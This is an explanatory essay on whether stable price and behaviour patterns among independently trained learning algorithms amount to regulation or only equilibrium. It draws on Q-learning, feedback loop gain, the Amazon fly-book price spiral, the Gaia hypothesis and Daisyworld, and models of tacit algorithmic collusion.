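# Undesigned stability among independently trained learning algorithms: regulation or only equilibrium?

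## How learning algorithms come to depend on one another

A learning algorithm is a computer program that changes its behaviour in response to results. Shops use such programs to set prices, trading firms to buy and sell securities, and online platforms to choose which songs or videos to show. Many of these programs share a market with others like them. When two shops compete, each shop's earnings depend on the prices that both shops' programs set, so each program adapts to conditions that the other keeps changing.

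This mutual adaptation can produce a regime, a lasting pattern of joint behaviour that no owner designed, such as prices that stay high for months. Some regimes also recover from shocks. When an experimenter pushes one price down, prices return to where they were a few rounds later. Scientists have long argued about a seemingly similar idea on a much larger scale, the Gaia hypothesis that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable without anyone having planned it. The question about algorithms is whether their regimes are regulation of that kind, or only equilibria with no goal at the level of the whole.

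Automated pricing is now common. In a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) treats its spread through many sectors as an established fact.

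### Separate owners, separate rewards

Two algorithms count as independently trained here when different owners run them, each receives its own reward (its own firm's profit, for instance), and neither program contains a common objective. They do not need to exchange messages. A fleet of warehouse robots that one company trains to maximize the total number of parcels they move would not qualify.

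Computer scientists use a related term, "independent learning", a little differently. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), an independent learner is an agent that treats every other agent as part of its environment and learns only from its own observations. This definition applies regardless of who owns the agent. In the paper's experiments, all the agents pooled their experience in a single neural network, an arrangement that rival shops would be unlikely to agree to.

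Independence also comes in degrees. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own uses. The training data of these models overlap heavily. Two such agents can make the same mistake at the same moment even if they have different owners and rewards. A pattern they produce together may then result as much from their common origin as from their interaction.

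### Q-learning

Much of the research on pricing uses one simple method, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of all the profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profit counting for less. For a shop, the action is the price to charge, and the state might be the pair of prices that the shop and its rival charged last time. With seven possible prices, there are 49 such pairs, so the table has 343 cells.

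The program starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects one cell after each move:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the state in which the program acted, and a is the action it took.
- π is the reward that followed, here the profit for the period.
- s′ is the state that comes next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in that state's row, taken over all the actions a′ available there.
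- δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of future profit.
- α, the learning rate, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far new information replaces old.

Suppose a cell holds 40, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The shop earns 3 and arrives in a state whose best cell holds 42. The bracket comes to 3 + 0.95 × 42 = 42.9, and the cell moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 40 to 40.29. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) gives the same rule more clearly as the old value plus α times the gap between the bracket and the old value.

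A program that always took the action with the highest number would never learn how well the others perform. The usual remedy is to pick a random action a small fraction ε of the time and the one that looks best otherwise. This reduces profit because many random prices are bad, and learning is slow because each move corrects only one cell. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning.

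Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, for one learner in a world with fixed laws, the method arrives at the best policy under certain conditions, which include trying every action in every state repeatedly. With a second learner, the laws are no longer fixed. For example, the profit from the action in the cell "charge 3 when both of us charged 3 last time" depends on what the rival charges next. If the rival's program begins to undercut, because it is exploring or because its own table has changed, the same action in the same state earns less than before, and the number in the cell is out of date. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't, because the other agents have updated theirs.

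Each seller's prices therefore affect the values in the other's table, and those values determine the prices to which the first seller's table then adjusts. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), in which each seller's algorithm also keeps its own table, concludes that convergence is therefore no longer guaranteed. Calvano and colleagues add that even if the algorithms do converge, nothing ensures in advance that they converge on good policies, so one has to run them to find out. Hammond and colleagues point to cases in which several Q-learners keep adjusting to one another in a cycle and never settle.

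When the programs do settle, they are in an equilibrium in the broad sense, a joint state that no participant has reason to leave, judging by its own estimates. A Q-learner's estimates are the numbers in its table, and those can be wrong. Once exploration has faded, the cell for a price that the program seldom tried keeps its last value. If that value is too low, the program does not choose the price and so never corrects the cell. Economists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each participant's beliefs fit what it observes but may be false about moves it never tries. In a Nash equilibrium, participants are right to stay, because none could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

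### Two sellers who follow each other

Nobody can follow 343 changing cells by hand, so we begin with two sellers whose rules are fixed. They take turns setting prices, and each charges 1 plus half of the rival's last price. If the rival charged 2, the rule gives 1 + 1 = 2, so if both sellers charge 2, they keep charging 2.

The rule gives the most profitable reply to the rival's price in a market where each seller has no costs and sells 2 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If both charge $2, each sells 2 units and earns $4, and a seller who moved alone to $1 or $3 would earn only $3. The price of $2 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both would earn more at $3, where each would make $6, but either could then cut its price to $2.50 and earn $6.25. A price above the one-period Nash price is called supracompetitive, and much of the dispute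 about pricing algorithms is over what could keep prices there despite the incentive to undercut.

If an outsider forces one of the sellers to charge 3 once, the rival replies with 2.50. The first seller, free again, charges 2.25, the rival charges 2.125, and so on back towards 2, with each reply halving the distance. A state that a system moves towards in this way is called an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin. Here the basin contains every possible price, so the pair ends at 2 even if it starts at 100.

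Other rules have smaller basins. If both sellers add 4 instead of 1 whenever the rival's last price was 5 or more, there are two attractors, 2 and 8. A push from 2 to 3 dies away as before, but a push to 6 brings replies of 7, 7.50 and 7.75, and both prices settle at 8. This is why W. Ross Ashby insisted in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a founding text on self-regulating systems, that a claim of stability is incomplete unless the disturbance is specified. His example is a pencil standing on its flat end, which may come back from a tilt of one degree but fall over at five.

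Feedback, in Ashby's usage, exists between two parts when each affects the other. How the two sellers respond to a disturbance depends on the loop gain, the factor by which the disturbance grows or shrinks on one trip round the loop. In the original example, the disturbance halves on its way to the rival and again on its way back, so the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simple loop like this one, where a higher price on one side raises the price on the other, a disturbance dies out if the gain is below one and grows if it is above one.

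Ashby used practically the same system to warn against arguing in words alone. In his version, which is the sellers' market with prices measured as distances from 2, each of two quantities equals half of the other's last value. Working through the numbers shows that the pair converges, although someone who reasoned only that each quantity pushes the other upward would see a vicious circle and conclude that the pair must run away.

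The number 2 appears in neither seller's rule. The same seller will charge 3 against a rival who always charges 4. Ashby stated the general principle that we can't work out how a whole behaves from how its parts behave unless we also know how the parts are coupled. The coupling can include details that people don't usually think of as part of the algorithm. For instance, Conjeaud and colleagues study whether the sellers revise their prices at the same time, which in practice may depend on events such as a change in stock.

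Under fixed rules, only prices change, but when the algorithms learn, their strategies also become variables, as Hammond and colleagues put it, governed by the learning algorithms and settings such as the learning rate. Experimenters often separate these two kinds of change by switching learning off, which freezes each algorithm's policy, and then forcing one algorithm to change its price for a single period while they record how all of them react. This is called an impulse-response test, and forcing one of the two sellers to charge 3 was a small version of it.

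### The Making of a Fly

In 2011, a loop with nearly the same structure ran out of control on Amazon. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to the site to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for several days and explained the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

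Once a day a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller named bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, in which case it needed a margin to cover buying the book from someone else.

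The product of the two factors, the loop gain, is about 1.268, so prices rose by 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. The recorded prices closely match this rate. Eight rounds of increases from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded early on give $23.70 million, and the recorded peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. Under these two rules, prices stay constant only at zero and rise from any starting point above it.

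The climb ended when someone at Profnath noticed it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), and on 19 April Profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's rule then lowered its price to $134.97. If both rules had kept running, the prices would have passed $20 million again in a little over seven weeks.

Neither of these programs learned anything, so the case is not evidence about how learning algorithms behave. It is useful because it differs so little from the example of the two imaginary sellers. In both markets, each seller raises its price when the other does, but one pair's prices settle while the other pair's keep growing. The outcome depends on the product of the two sellers' multipliers, which neither owner could have worked out from its own rule alone.

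Other loops have the opposite sign. A thermostat, for example, opposes the disturbance by turning on the heating when the room cools. Engineers call this negative feedback, and they often want a high loop gain because it holds the output close to its target. But *Feedback loop*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, explains that a correction that arrives late enough will add to the error it was meant to cancel, and if the gain is still above one at that point, the system oscillates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a market that fails to settle even though each seller's response opposes the surge in demand. A seller trims its price, and a large population of automated buyers switches to it all at once. The seller responds by raising its price, and the buyers all leave for the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn.

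### Prices, trades and recommendations

Researchers have studied this dependence most closely in pricing. Each seller's program observes its rivals' prices and its own profits. The disputed outcome is tacit collusion, in which sellers reach prices that benefit them jointly at their customers' expense, without agreeing or communicating. Competition law has mostly worked by banning secret deals, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts, but tacit collusion involves no such deal. The survey of earlier results in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) shows that whether learning sellers reach high prices or the Nash price depends on the algorithm and the market.

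Trading programs affect one another through the market price, since each purchase or sale shifts the price on which the others act. They may settle into joint restraint, each holding back from trades that would worsen the market for all of them. Programs with similar strategies that respond to the same signal can also fail together by all selling at once. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it.

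Recommender systems, which choose what a platform's users see next, influence their own training data through those users. The system learns from clicks, users can only click on what it shows them, and over time their tastes may move towards what they are shown. A music service that rarely plays jazz to a listener collects little evidence that the listener might like jazz, and the listener has little chance to acquire the taste. The service's estimate then matches the listener's behaviour but may still be wrong, much as a Q-learner's table can fit everything the learner observes and still be wrong. Musicians and video makers also adapt by producing more of what the system promotes.

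### Recovery and regulation

The two sellers' prices return to 2 after a disturbance, much as a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees, except that nobody chose 2 as the target. Regulation usually means feedback that holds a variable within a range despite disturbances, but feedback between these sellers slows recovery from a brief disturbance and enlarges the effect of a lasting one. If one seller is made to charge 3 for a turn while its rival stays at 2, the first seller returns to 2 on its next turn. If the rival can respond, each seller reacts to the other's higher price, and recovery takes several rounds. If one seller permanently adds a dollar to the price it would otherwise charge, its price rises to 3 against a fixed rival and to about 3.33 when the rival responds.

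Learned responses need not work like this, and nothing so far rules out a pair of algorithms whose reactions do hold a price in place. Even so, the algorithms might not be pursuing that price. Ashby counted goal-seeking behaviour as an example of stability around an equilibrium, but he also observed that burning petrol returns to the fully lit state after being half put out, and few people would say a fire has a goal. When a joint pattern among algorithms recovers from a disturbance, does anything regulate it, and does the whole system have a goal?

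## The Gaia hypothesis and regulation without a designer

Estimates from the early 1970s made the Sun at least 30 percent brighter than it was when life began, yet the Earth seems to have had liquid water throughout. The British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis doubted that this was luck. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (1974), they proposed that life took control of the planet's environment soon after life began and has kept it habitable since. Homeostasis is a system's ability to hold its own conditions roughly constant, as a human body does with its temperature. Gaia was their name for all living things together with the parts of the Earth they actively interact with.

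If the Gaia hypothesis is right, the Earth can regulate its temperature even though no microbe or tree knows what that temperature is or intends to regulate it. A market full of learning algorithms might then also regulate itself without any of the algorithms intending it.

### Effect, stability and benefit

Under the Gaia hypothesis, life affects the planet's environment, stabilises it, and does so for its own benefit. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

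Few scientists now dispute that life affects the environment. Methane reacts with oxygen and lasts only about seven years in the air, so it would soon disappear if microbes did not keep producing it. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that the present concentrations of the two gases are at least 30 orders of magnitude from chemical equilibrium. By contrast, the atmospheres of Mars and Venus are close to equilibrium.

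The evidence that life stabilises the environment is more open to dispute. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that, with air like today's and a weaker early Sun, the Earth's surface would have been between −5 and −16 °C, and they argued that only an active process could have kept the oceans from freezing. Geologists have since found signs that ice covered nearly the whole planet more than once. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, reports that critics take these episodes as proof that nothing regulated the temperature and that life was lucky to survive, while defenders reply that regulation need not be perfect. Steadiness alone would not settle the matter, because any planet that receives sunlight and gives off heat should reach some steady state, with or without life, as Hermida and Okasha (2025) point out in *Function, chance and purpose in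 the biosphere*. But the Earth's state remained habitable for so long that this may need a special explanation.

The most troublesome claim was that regulation benefits life. Lovelock and Margulis described the atmosphere as a "contrivance" and asked what each gas was for. They estimated that the biosphere spends as much as 5 percent of its photosynthetic energy on making methane, and inferred that methane must have an important purpose, perhaps to carry hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes and leaves oxygen behind. They also thought that countering a harmful trend would require both a mechanism for opposing it and "a system able to sense the trend". Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour (2020), in *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, consider goal-directed behaviour on a global scale the most challenging part of the hypothesis, because it seemed to require an engineer where none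 exists.

### Daisyworld

Lovelock's answer was an imaginary planet on which regulation needs no engineer. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, published its equations. Daisyworld has no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two species, a black daisy and a white one. Both grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing below 5 °C and above 40 °C. In between, the growth rate β depends on the local temperature T:

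β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Each species spreads in proportion to β, to the area it already covers and to x, the share of the planet that is still bare. Death removes 30 percent of its area per unit of time:

change in area = area × (x × β − 0.3)

The colours matter because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight. Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects, and it is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. The planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much heat as it absorbs:

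σ × (planet's temperature + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

Here A is the planet's average albedo, L is the brightness of its sun relative to a standard value of 1, 917 is the sunlight in watts per square metre when L is 1, and σ is a physical constant. Dark patches are warmer than the planet as a whole and light patches are cooler. In the simplified version of the model, a patch's temperature equals the planet's temperature plus 20 × (A − the patch's albedo). Black patches are therefore always 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

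A surviving species covers a constant area only when x × β equals 0.3. The two species share the same bare ground, so when both areas are constant, both species must have the same β. Because the growth curve is symmetrical and the patches are 10 degrees apart, the black patches must be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, each five degrees from the optimum. Then β is 0.918, about 33 percent of the planet is bare, and daisies cover the other 67 percent.

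Suppose something warms the whole planet by 2 degrees. The black patches, now at 29.5 °C, are further from the optimum, and their β drops to 0.84. The white patches, at 19.5 °C, are closer to it, and their β rises to 0.97. The product x × β is now about 0.27 for the black daisies, below the death rate, and 0.32 for the white ones, above it. White daisies spread and black daisies die back, so the planet reflects more light and cools.

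The same shift in the mix occurs if the sun slowly brightens. Solving the equations at five levels of brightness gives these results:

| Brightness L | Lifeless planet | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 55% | 12% | 25 °C |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 27% | 40% | 22 °C |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 10% | 58% | 20 °C |
| 1.5 | 59 °C | 0% | 70% | 25 °C |
| 1.6 | 64 °C | 0% | 0% | 64 °C |

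As the sun's luminosity rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the lifeless planet warms by 30 degrees, while Daisyworld cools slightly. The daisy patches stay at 17.5 and 27.5 °C, but a growing share of them are the cooler white kind, so the average falls. Feedback on Daisyworld more than cancels a lasting change in sunlight, whereas feedback between the two imaginary sellers enlarged the effect of a lasting change in one seller's pricing. Yet nothing on Daisyworld measures the planet's average temperature or compares it with a target. The equations include 22.5 °C only as the temperature that suits each daisy.

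Regulation weakens when one colour of daisy dies out. In *Daisyworld*, a review of 25 years of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that both species survive at brightnesses from 0.75 to 1.38. Above that range there are no black daisies left to replace, and the white ones already cover almost as much ground as they can, so the planet warms. Once the white patches pass 22.5 °C, extra warmth slows their growth. They then cover less ground, so the planet absorbs more light and warms further. At a brightness of about 1.56, the gain of this loop reaches one, the white daisies die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31 to about 62 °C.

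Dimming the sun a little does not bring the daisies back, because a few white daisies can start to spread on a bare planet only when the brightness is down to about 1.22. Between 1.22 and 1.56, the planet therefore has two attractors, one with daisies and one without, and its history determines which one it is in.

### Is the regulation built in?

Watson and Lovelock tested how much their result depended on the colours they chose. They added white clouds that formed only over black daisies, so that both species cooled the planet. The white daisies went extinct, but the black ones still regulated the temperature. Watson and Lovelock traced this to the peaked growth curve. Whether daisies warm or cool the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a range where more daisies mean slower growth, and a stable point exists there.

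They concluded that the model is always more stable with daisies than without them. Wood and colleagues, however, describe later variants in which life disrupts or destroys regulation. They also call the original model a special case, uncommon in nature, because a daisy changes the temperature of its own patch and of the whole planet in the same direction. In a cold spell, a black daisy warms itself, which helps it spread, and its spread warms the rest of the planet.

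Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) report in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that Doolittle, a molecular biologist who entered this debate in 1981, complained that Daisyworld's regulation is "baked in". Boyle makes much the same point by comparing the daisies with the two hormones that control blood sugar. Natural selection fitted the hormones to their task, but on Daisyworld the modellers' assumptions ensure that the species favoured by a change in temperature is also the one that reverses it.

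Arthur and Wilkinson reply that Doolittle overlooked decades of later models in which the organisms evolve. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation of the relevant trait, followed by natural selection, can create temperature regulation on Daisyworld and extend its range. The Flask model, which departs further from the original, simulates microbes in well-mixed fluid. Each microbe's genes, which can all mutate, determine which nutrients it consumes, which it excretes and how it incidentally alters conditions such as temperature or acidity. Recycling reliably emerges without being programmed, because a mutant that can live on another microbe's waste has a food supply to itself.

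Temperature regulation also emerges when the modellers connect many flasks. Lenton (2025) explains in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that communities which improve their own surroundings grow denser and spread into neighbouring flasks, outcompeting communities that spoil theirs. This is a good answer to the objection that modellers always build the regulation in themselves, but the mechanism does not extend to the whole Earth. Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018) observe in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that the world is a single flask for gases such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, which mix through the entire atmosphere. A community that improves the air therefore improves it equally for its rivals.

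### One biosphere, no offspring

The biologist Richard Dawkins raised this problem in 1982, in an argument that Meynell and Lopez (2025) quote at length in *Gaia*. Animals regulate their bodies well because individuals with better regulation passed on more of their genes. The Earth could have acquired its regulation in the same way only if there had been rival Gaias on other planets, most of them now dead, and the successful ones had sent copies of their life to new planets.

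Dawkins also doubted that selection among the organisms of one planet could produce planetary regulation. If a plant used energy to produce oxygen for the good of all, a mutant that saved the energy would breathe the same air and leave more offspring, so its descendants would take over. Doolittle, then a critic of Gaia, had argued in 1981 that such mutants might not suffer any penalty for thousands or millions of years, and by then they would have replaced the rest of the population.

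Lenton answers that Gaia never depended on sacrifice. Its defenders came to agree that it rests mainly on by-products, which organisms release while doing things that benefit themselves. Oxygen, for example, is a waste product of photosynthesis, and a plant would gain nothing by withholding it. In such cases, cheats have no advantage. But waste can also be poisonous, and when oxygen first built up in the air, it killed many of the organisms then alive. A defender of Gaia still has to explain why the by-products of millions of species should together produce stability.

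### Selection without offspring

Doolittle later came to favour Gaia and proposed a kind of selection that could apply to it, selection by survival, which does not require reproduction. Suppose that, of 1,000 inhabited planets, half happen to have a stabilising feature and a 90 percent chance of surviving each billion years, while the rest have a 50 percent chance. After four billion years, about 328 planets of the stable kind and 31 of the other remain. The stable share has risen from 50 to 91 percent without any planet reproducing. Survivors also have more time to acquire further stabilising features. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) still accepts that Gaia fails the standard conditions for natural selection, and argues for widening them to include differences in persistence.

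Hermida and Okasha accept this as natural selection as long as there is a population of planets. With one planet they see no selection, because nothing can become more or less common. They also see no way to test the idea. If a coin with a slight bias towards heads lands heads on its only toss, nobody can tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. Likewise, the Earth has survived once, and might have done so without its stabilising features.

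Lenton and colleagues propose sequential selection, which needs only one planet because the trials follow one another in time. Its model is the homeostat, a machine that Ashby built in the late 1940s from four wartime bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of the machine's main variables left a set range, it kept rewiring itself at random until it reached an arrangement that held the variables in range.

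A new form of life may alter a planet's environment in a way that harms the life already there. Conditions then worsen, perhaps until only a few pockets of life remain. The survivors spread, new forms evolve among them, and the process repeats until some combination of life and environment is stable. That combination lasts until a new form of life or an outside shock upsets it. If stable and unstable combinations are equally likely to arise, but stable ones last 100 million years and unstable ones a million, the planet spends 99 percent of its time in a stable one. Because nothing improves the regulation once it is good enough to last, Lenton and colleagues describe the process as "satisficing rather than optimising".

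A planet that started from nothing after each collapse would not become more stable over time. In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2019) studied what happens when some diversity survives. In their simulations, species have random effects on one another and on how many individuals the environment can support. A few species that help each other usually dominate until a mutant breaks up the group, and after a period of turmoil another group takes over. On average, later groups are larger, more diverse and harder to disrupt.

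Lenton compares this with a gas molecule wandering through a series of connected boxes. The molecule spends most of its time in the largest box because that box contains the most places to be. Likewise, there are far more ways to make up a large and diverse biosphere than a small and simple one. Stability might therefore increase without anything aiming at it, but the trend is an average over many simulated worlds, and any single world may still die. Lenton finds the Earth's history consistent with such a trend, but the Earth is a single case, so a further test would be to look for life on other planets. Stars brighten with age, so if biospheres do tend to become more stable, astronomers should find living planets unusually often close to their stars, including some that would have overheated without life.

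### Competing cycles

Another way to address the problem of the single biosphere is to find a population inside it. Elements such as nitrogen cycle between chemical forms, with different microbes carrying out each step, and a cycle may have more than one route. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, modelled two such routes competing on one planet.

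In their model, species A and B recycle a nutrient by one route, and species C, D and B recycle it by another. The joint by-products of A and B slowly use up a chemical reservoir. When it runs out, the climate changes abruptly and the new conditions suppress C. The longer route then fails and the shorter one takes over, although selection within each species never favoured the genes of one route over those of the other. The takeover depends on timing. In one pair of runs, it occurred when the climate changed 10 times more slowly than the organisms evolved, but not when it changed 20 times more slowly.

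The result shows how selection by survival could act within a single planet, but it does not show that the winning route is good for life. In the simulations, the average level of the nutrient fell after the takeover, and Boyle and colleagues stress that the process does not steer the planet towards an optimum. They estimate the probability of the necessary chain of events at about 1 in 20 and expect the process to matter only in rare upheavals, such as the rise of oxygen more than two billion years ago.

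### Adaptation or by-product

If life does stabilise the Earth, whether it does so for its own benefit depends partly on what biologists mean by a function. A bird of paradise's courtship dance attracts both mates and predators. The dance evolved because it attracts mates, so that is its function, while attracting predators is a by-product. Dawkins objected that the Earth's habitability is at best a by-product of what organisms do for themselves.

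Hermida and Okasha show that a by-product at one level can still be an adaptation at a higher one. Species that reproduce sexually may outlast asexual species because their greater genetic variety helps them survive a crisis. If so, sex has a function for the species, however it arose. By contrast, when grey squirrels replace red ones because individual grey squirrels forage better, competition between individuals fully explains why one species survives and the other does not.

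A stabilising by-product could therefore become an adaptation of the biosphere if there were selection among biospheres. Hermida and Okasha think sequential selection is not selection of this kind, because it explains how one thing changed. They illustrate the difference with a class of musical children. If each child had years of lessons, the lessons explain why these children are musical. If the school admitted only children who passed a music exam, the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others. Darwinian explanations involve sorting, as the exam does, whereas the Earth's history resembles the lessons. Hermida and Okasha conclude that the traditional critique was basically correct.

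Dawkins showed that the Earth is not a Darwinian individual, meaning a member of a population that can undergo natural selection. Meynell and Lopez argue that it may still be an organism, because the two concepts are distinct. They compare it to a holobiont, an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in it, which may be an organism even if it does not reproduce as a unit. Lenton, who also defends Gaia, rejects the label because organisms constantly exchange materials with their surroundings, whereas the Earth recycles nearly everything within itself. Calling the Earth an organism avoids Dawkins's demand for rival planets, but it does not explain why its feedbacks are stabilising.

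Arthur and Wilkinson defend Gaia without either move. They argue that a theory of the Earth must be consistent with natural selection, as with thermodynamics, but that natural selection need not explain it. Similarly, nobody uses quantum mechanics to predict the weather. They take the hypothesis to be that the system of life and environment has behaviours of its own, such as temperature regulation, and that these are generally good for life. They do not mind whether the explanation counts as Darwinian.

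The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hermida and Okasha allow that sequential selection may be a valuable scientific idea, and deny only that it produces adaptations. Arthur and Wilkinson's argument does not depend on adaptations. So the Earth could regulate itself even if that regulation has no function in the evolutionary sense. Whether the Earth could still have a goal depends on what having a goal requires, and some philosophers do not think it requires a history of selection.

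### What algorithms would have to show

The arguments of these biologists and philosophers can be applied to pricing, trading and recommender programs, although none of them was writing about markets. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) comes closest. It treats reproduction and populations as just one way for selection to accumulate improvements, and it lists both Gaia and neural networks among its examples. Under these arguments, a pattern must do more than last to count as regulation.

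A Gaia-like system of algorithms would need a variable in the shared environment that the algorithms depend on, as daisies depend on temperature. This might be the general level of prices, other traders' willingness to buy and sell, or users' interest in a platform. The dependence is looser than in biology, because a pricing program that earns nothing keeps running until its owner replaces it, whereas an overheated daisy dies.

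The variable would also have to affect the participants in turn. On Amazon, neither bookseller's pricing rule depended on whether anyone bought *The Making of a Fly*, so even a price of $23 million did not change the rules. A Q-learner does receive such feedback, because its profits change its table of estimated values.

Finally, something would have to make the feedback stabilise the variable. Daisyworld resists a lasting change because warmth favours the daisies that cool the planet. A peak like the one in the daisies' growth curve is not enough, since each of the two imaginary sellers also earns most at a middling price, yet their responses to each other amplify a lasting change. An experimenter could test for similar resistance by imposing a lasting disturbance, such as a rise in costs, once with the programs free to respond and once with their responses switched off. If the variable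 moves less when they respond, the feedback is regulating it. The experimenter can repeat this test thousands of times, which is impossible with the Earth.

Selection might instead explain the stability, if unstable regimes break down and stable ones remain, or if owners keep the programs whose markets stay stable. Cheats would then matter again, because a seller that undercuts a high price gains at the others' expense, much as Dawkins's mutant does. If high prices arise only because each program pursues its own profit, they are a by-product in Hermida and Okasha's sense, even if every seller benefits.

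## The view that there are only equilibria

The simplest account of a lasting price pattern is that nothing regulates it. Each program uses its own learning rule to adjust its prices to increase its own reward, and the pattern results from how the programs affect one another through the market. Someone who knew the rules, the starting values and the customers' demand could calculate how prices would develop, apart from chance, without referring to a goal of the market. If assuming such a goal doesn't change any of the predictions, it doesn't help explain the pattern.

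The economists and computer scientists whose models best support this view write mainly about competition policy and do not ask whether markets have goals. They show that ordinary learning rules can raise prices without any threat or plan.

### Falling quantities

The mathematics of a system that settles can make it look purposeful. When the two imaginary sellers return to $2, the gap between the latest price and $2 halves with every reply. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, which keeps falling until the system comes to rest, a Lyapunov function. The height of a marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl is another example. With such a quantity in view, it is easy to describe the sellers as trying to minimise their gap, or the marble as trying to minimise its height.

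But a Lyapunov function summarizes motion that somebody has already described in other terms. The square of the gap or ten times the gap would work just as well. Under mild conditions, every resting point to which a system reliably returns has such a function, so finding one shows only that the point is stable. Wu and Zeevi (2026) use one this way in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, as a step in proving that certain prices converge.

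A related idea in game theory is the potential, a single quantity for the whole game that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Players who each improve their own payoff therefore raise the potential, as if they shared an aim.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. Each firm's most profitable price is then (10 + its rival's price) / 4. If both charge $3.33, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium, and each earns $22.22. Their joint profit is highest when both charge $5 and earn $25 each.

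The potential of this game is the firms' joint profit minus the product of their two prices. If both firms start at a price of $5 and take turns choosing their best reply, the potential climbs from 25 to its maximum of 33.3, while their joint profit falls from $50 to $44.40. The potential describes very well where the firms are heading, but it would be a strange goal for them to have, since neither firm receives it or has any use for it, and both end up with less profit.

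### Sellers who leave out their rivals

In this market, a firm that charges $5 could raise its profit from $25 to about $28.10 by cutting its price to $3.75 if its rival stayed at $5, but it may never find this out.

Suppose each firm records only its own prices and sales and fits a straight line to them, and the two firms' prices have always moved together. When both charged $3, each sold 7 units, and when both charged $4, each sold 6. Each firm concludes that it loses one sale for every dollar it adds to its price, so it estimates demand as 10 − price. In fact, it loses two sales for every dollar it adds and gains one for every dollar its rival adds. The price that maximises price × (10 − price) is $5, which is also the joint monopoly price. Each firm arrives at it by accident, because it mistakes the combined effect of both prices for the effect of its own.

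The firm expects to sell 5 units at $5, and it does. It is wrong only about what would happen if it changed its price alone, which it never does. This is a self-confirming equilibrium and involves no retaliation.

Statisticians call the error omitted-variable bias. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) give the general version, in which perfectly correlated prices reduce the estimated effect of a firm's own price by the full effect of the rival's price. Partly correlated prices reduce it by less. If the rival's price has typically moved by r dollars for each dollar change in the firm's own, Wu and Zeevi's equation for the resting price gives 10/(3 − r) in this example, which is $3.33 when r is 0, $4 when r is 0.5 and $5 when r is 1.

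### Why prices move together

One reason the prices of independent sellers can be correlated is that the sellers experiment at the same time. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) studies sellers who keep testing small price changes, estimate demand from the results and move part of the way towards the price that looks best. It lists several ways in which these tests can coincide without anyone arranging it. For example, Amazon limits how often software can request price updates, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times, and some repricing tools reset prices at night.

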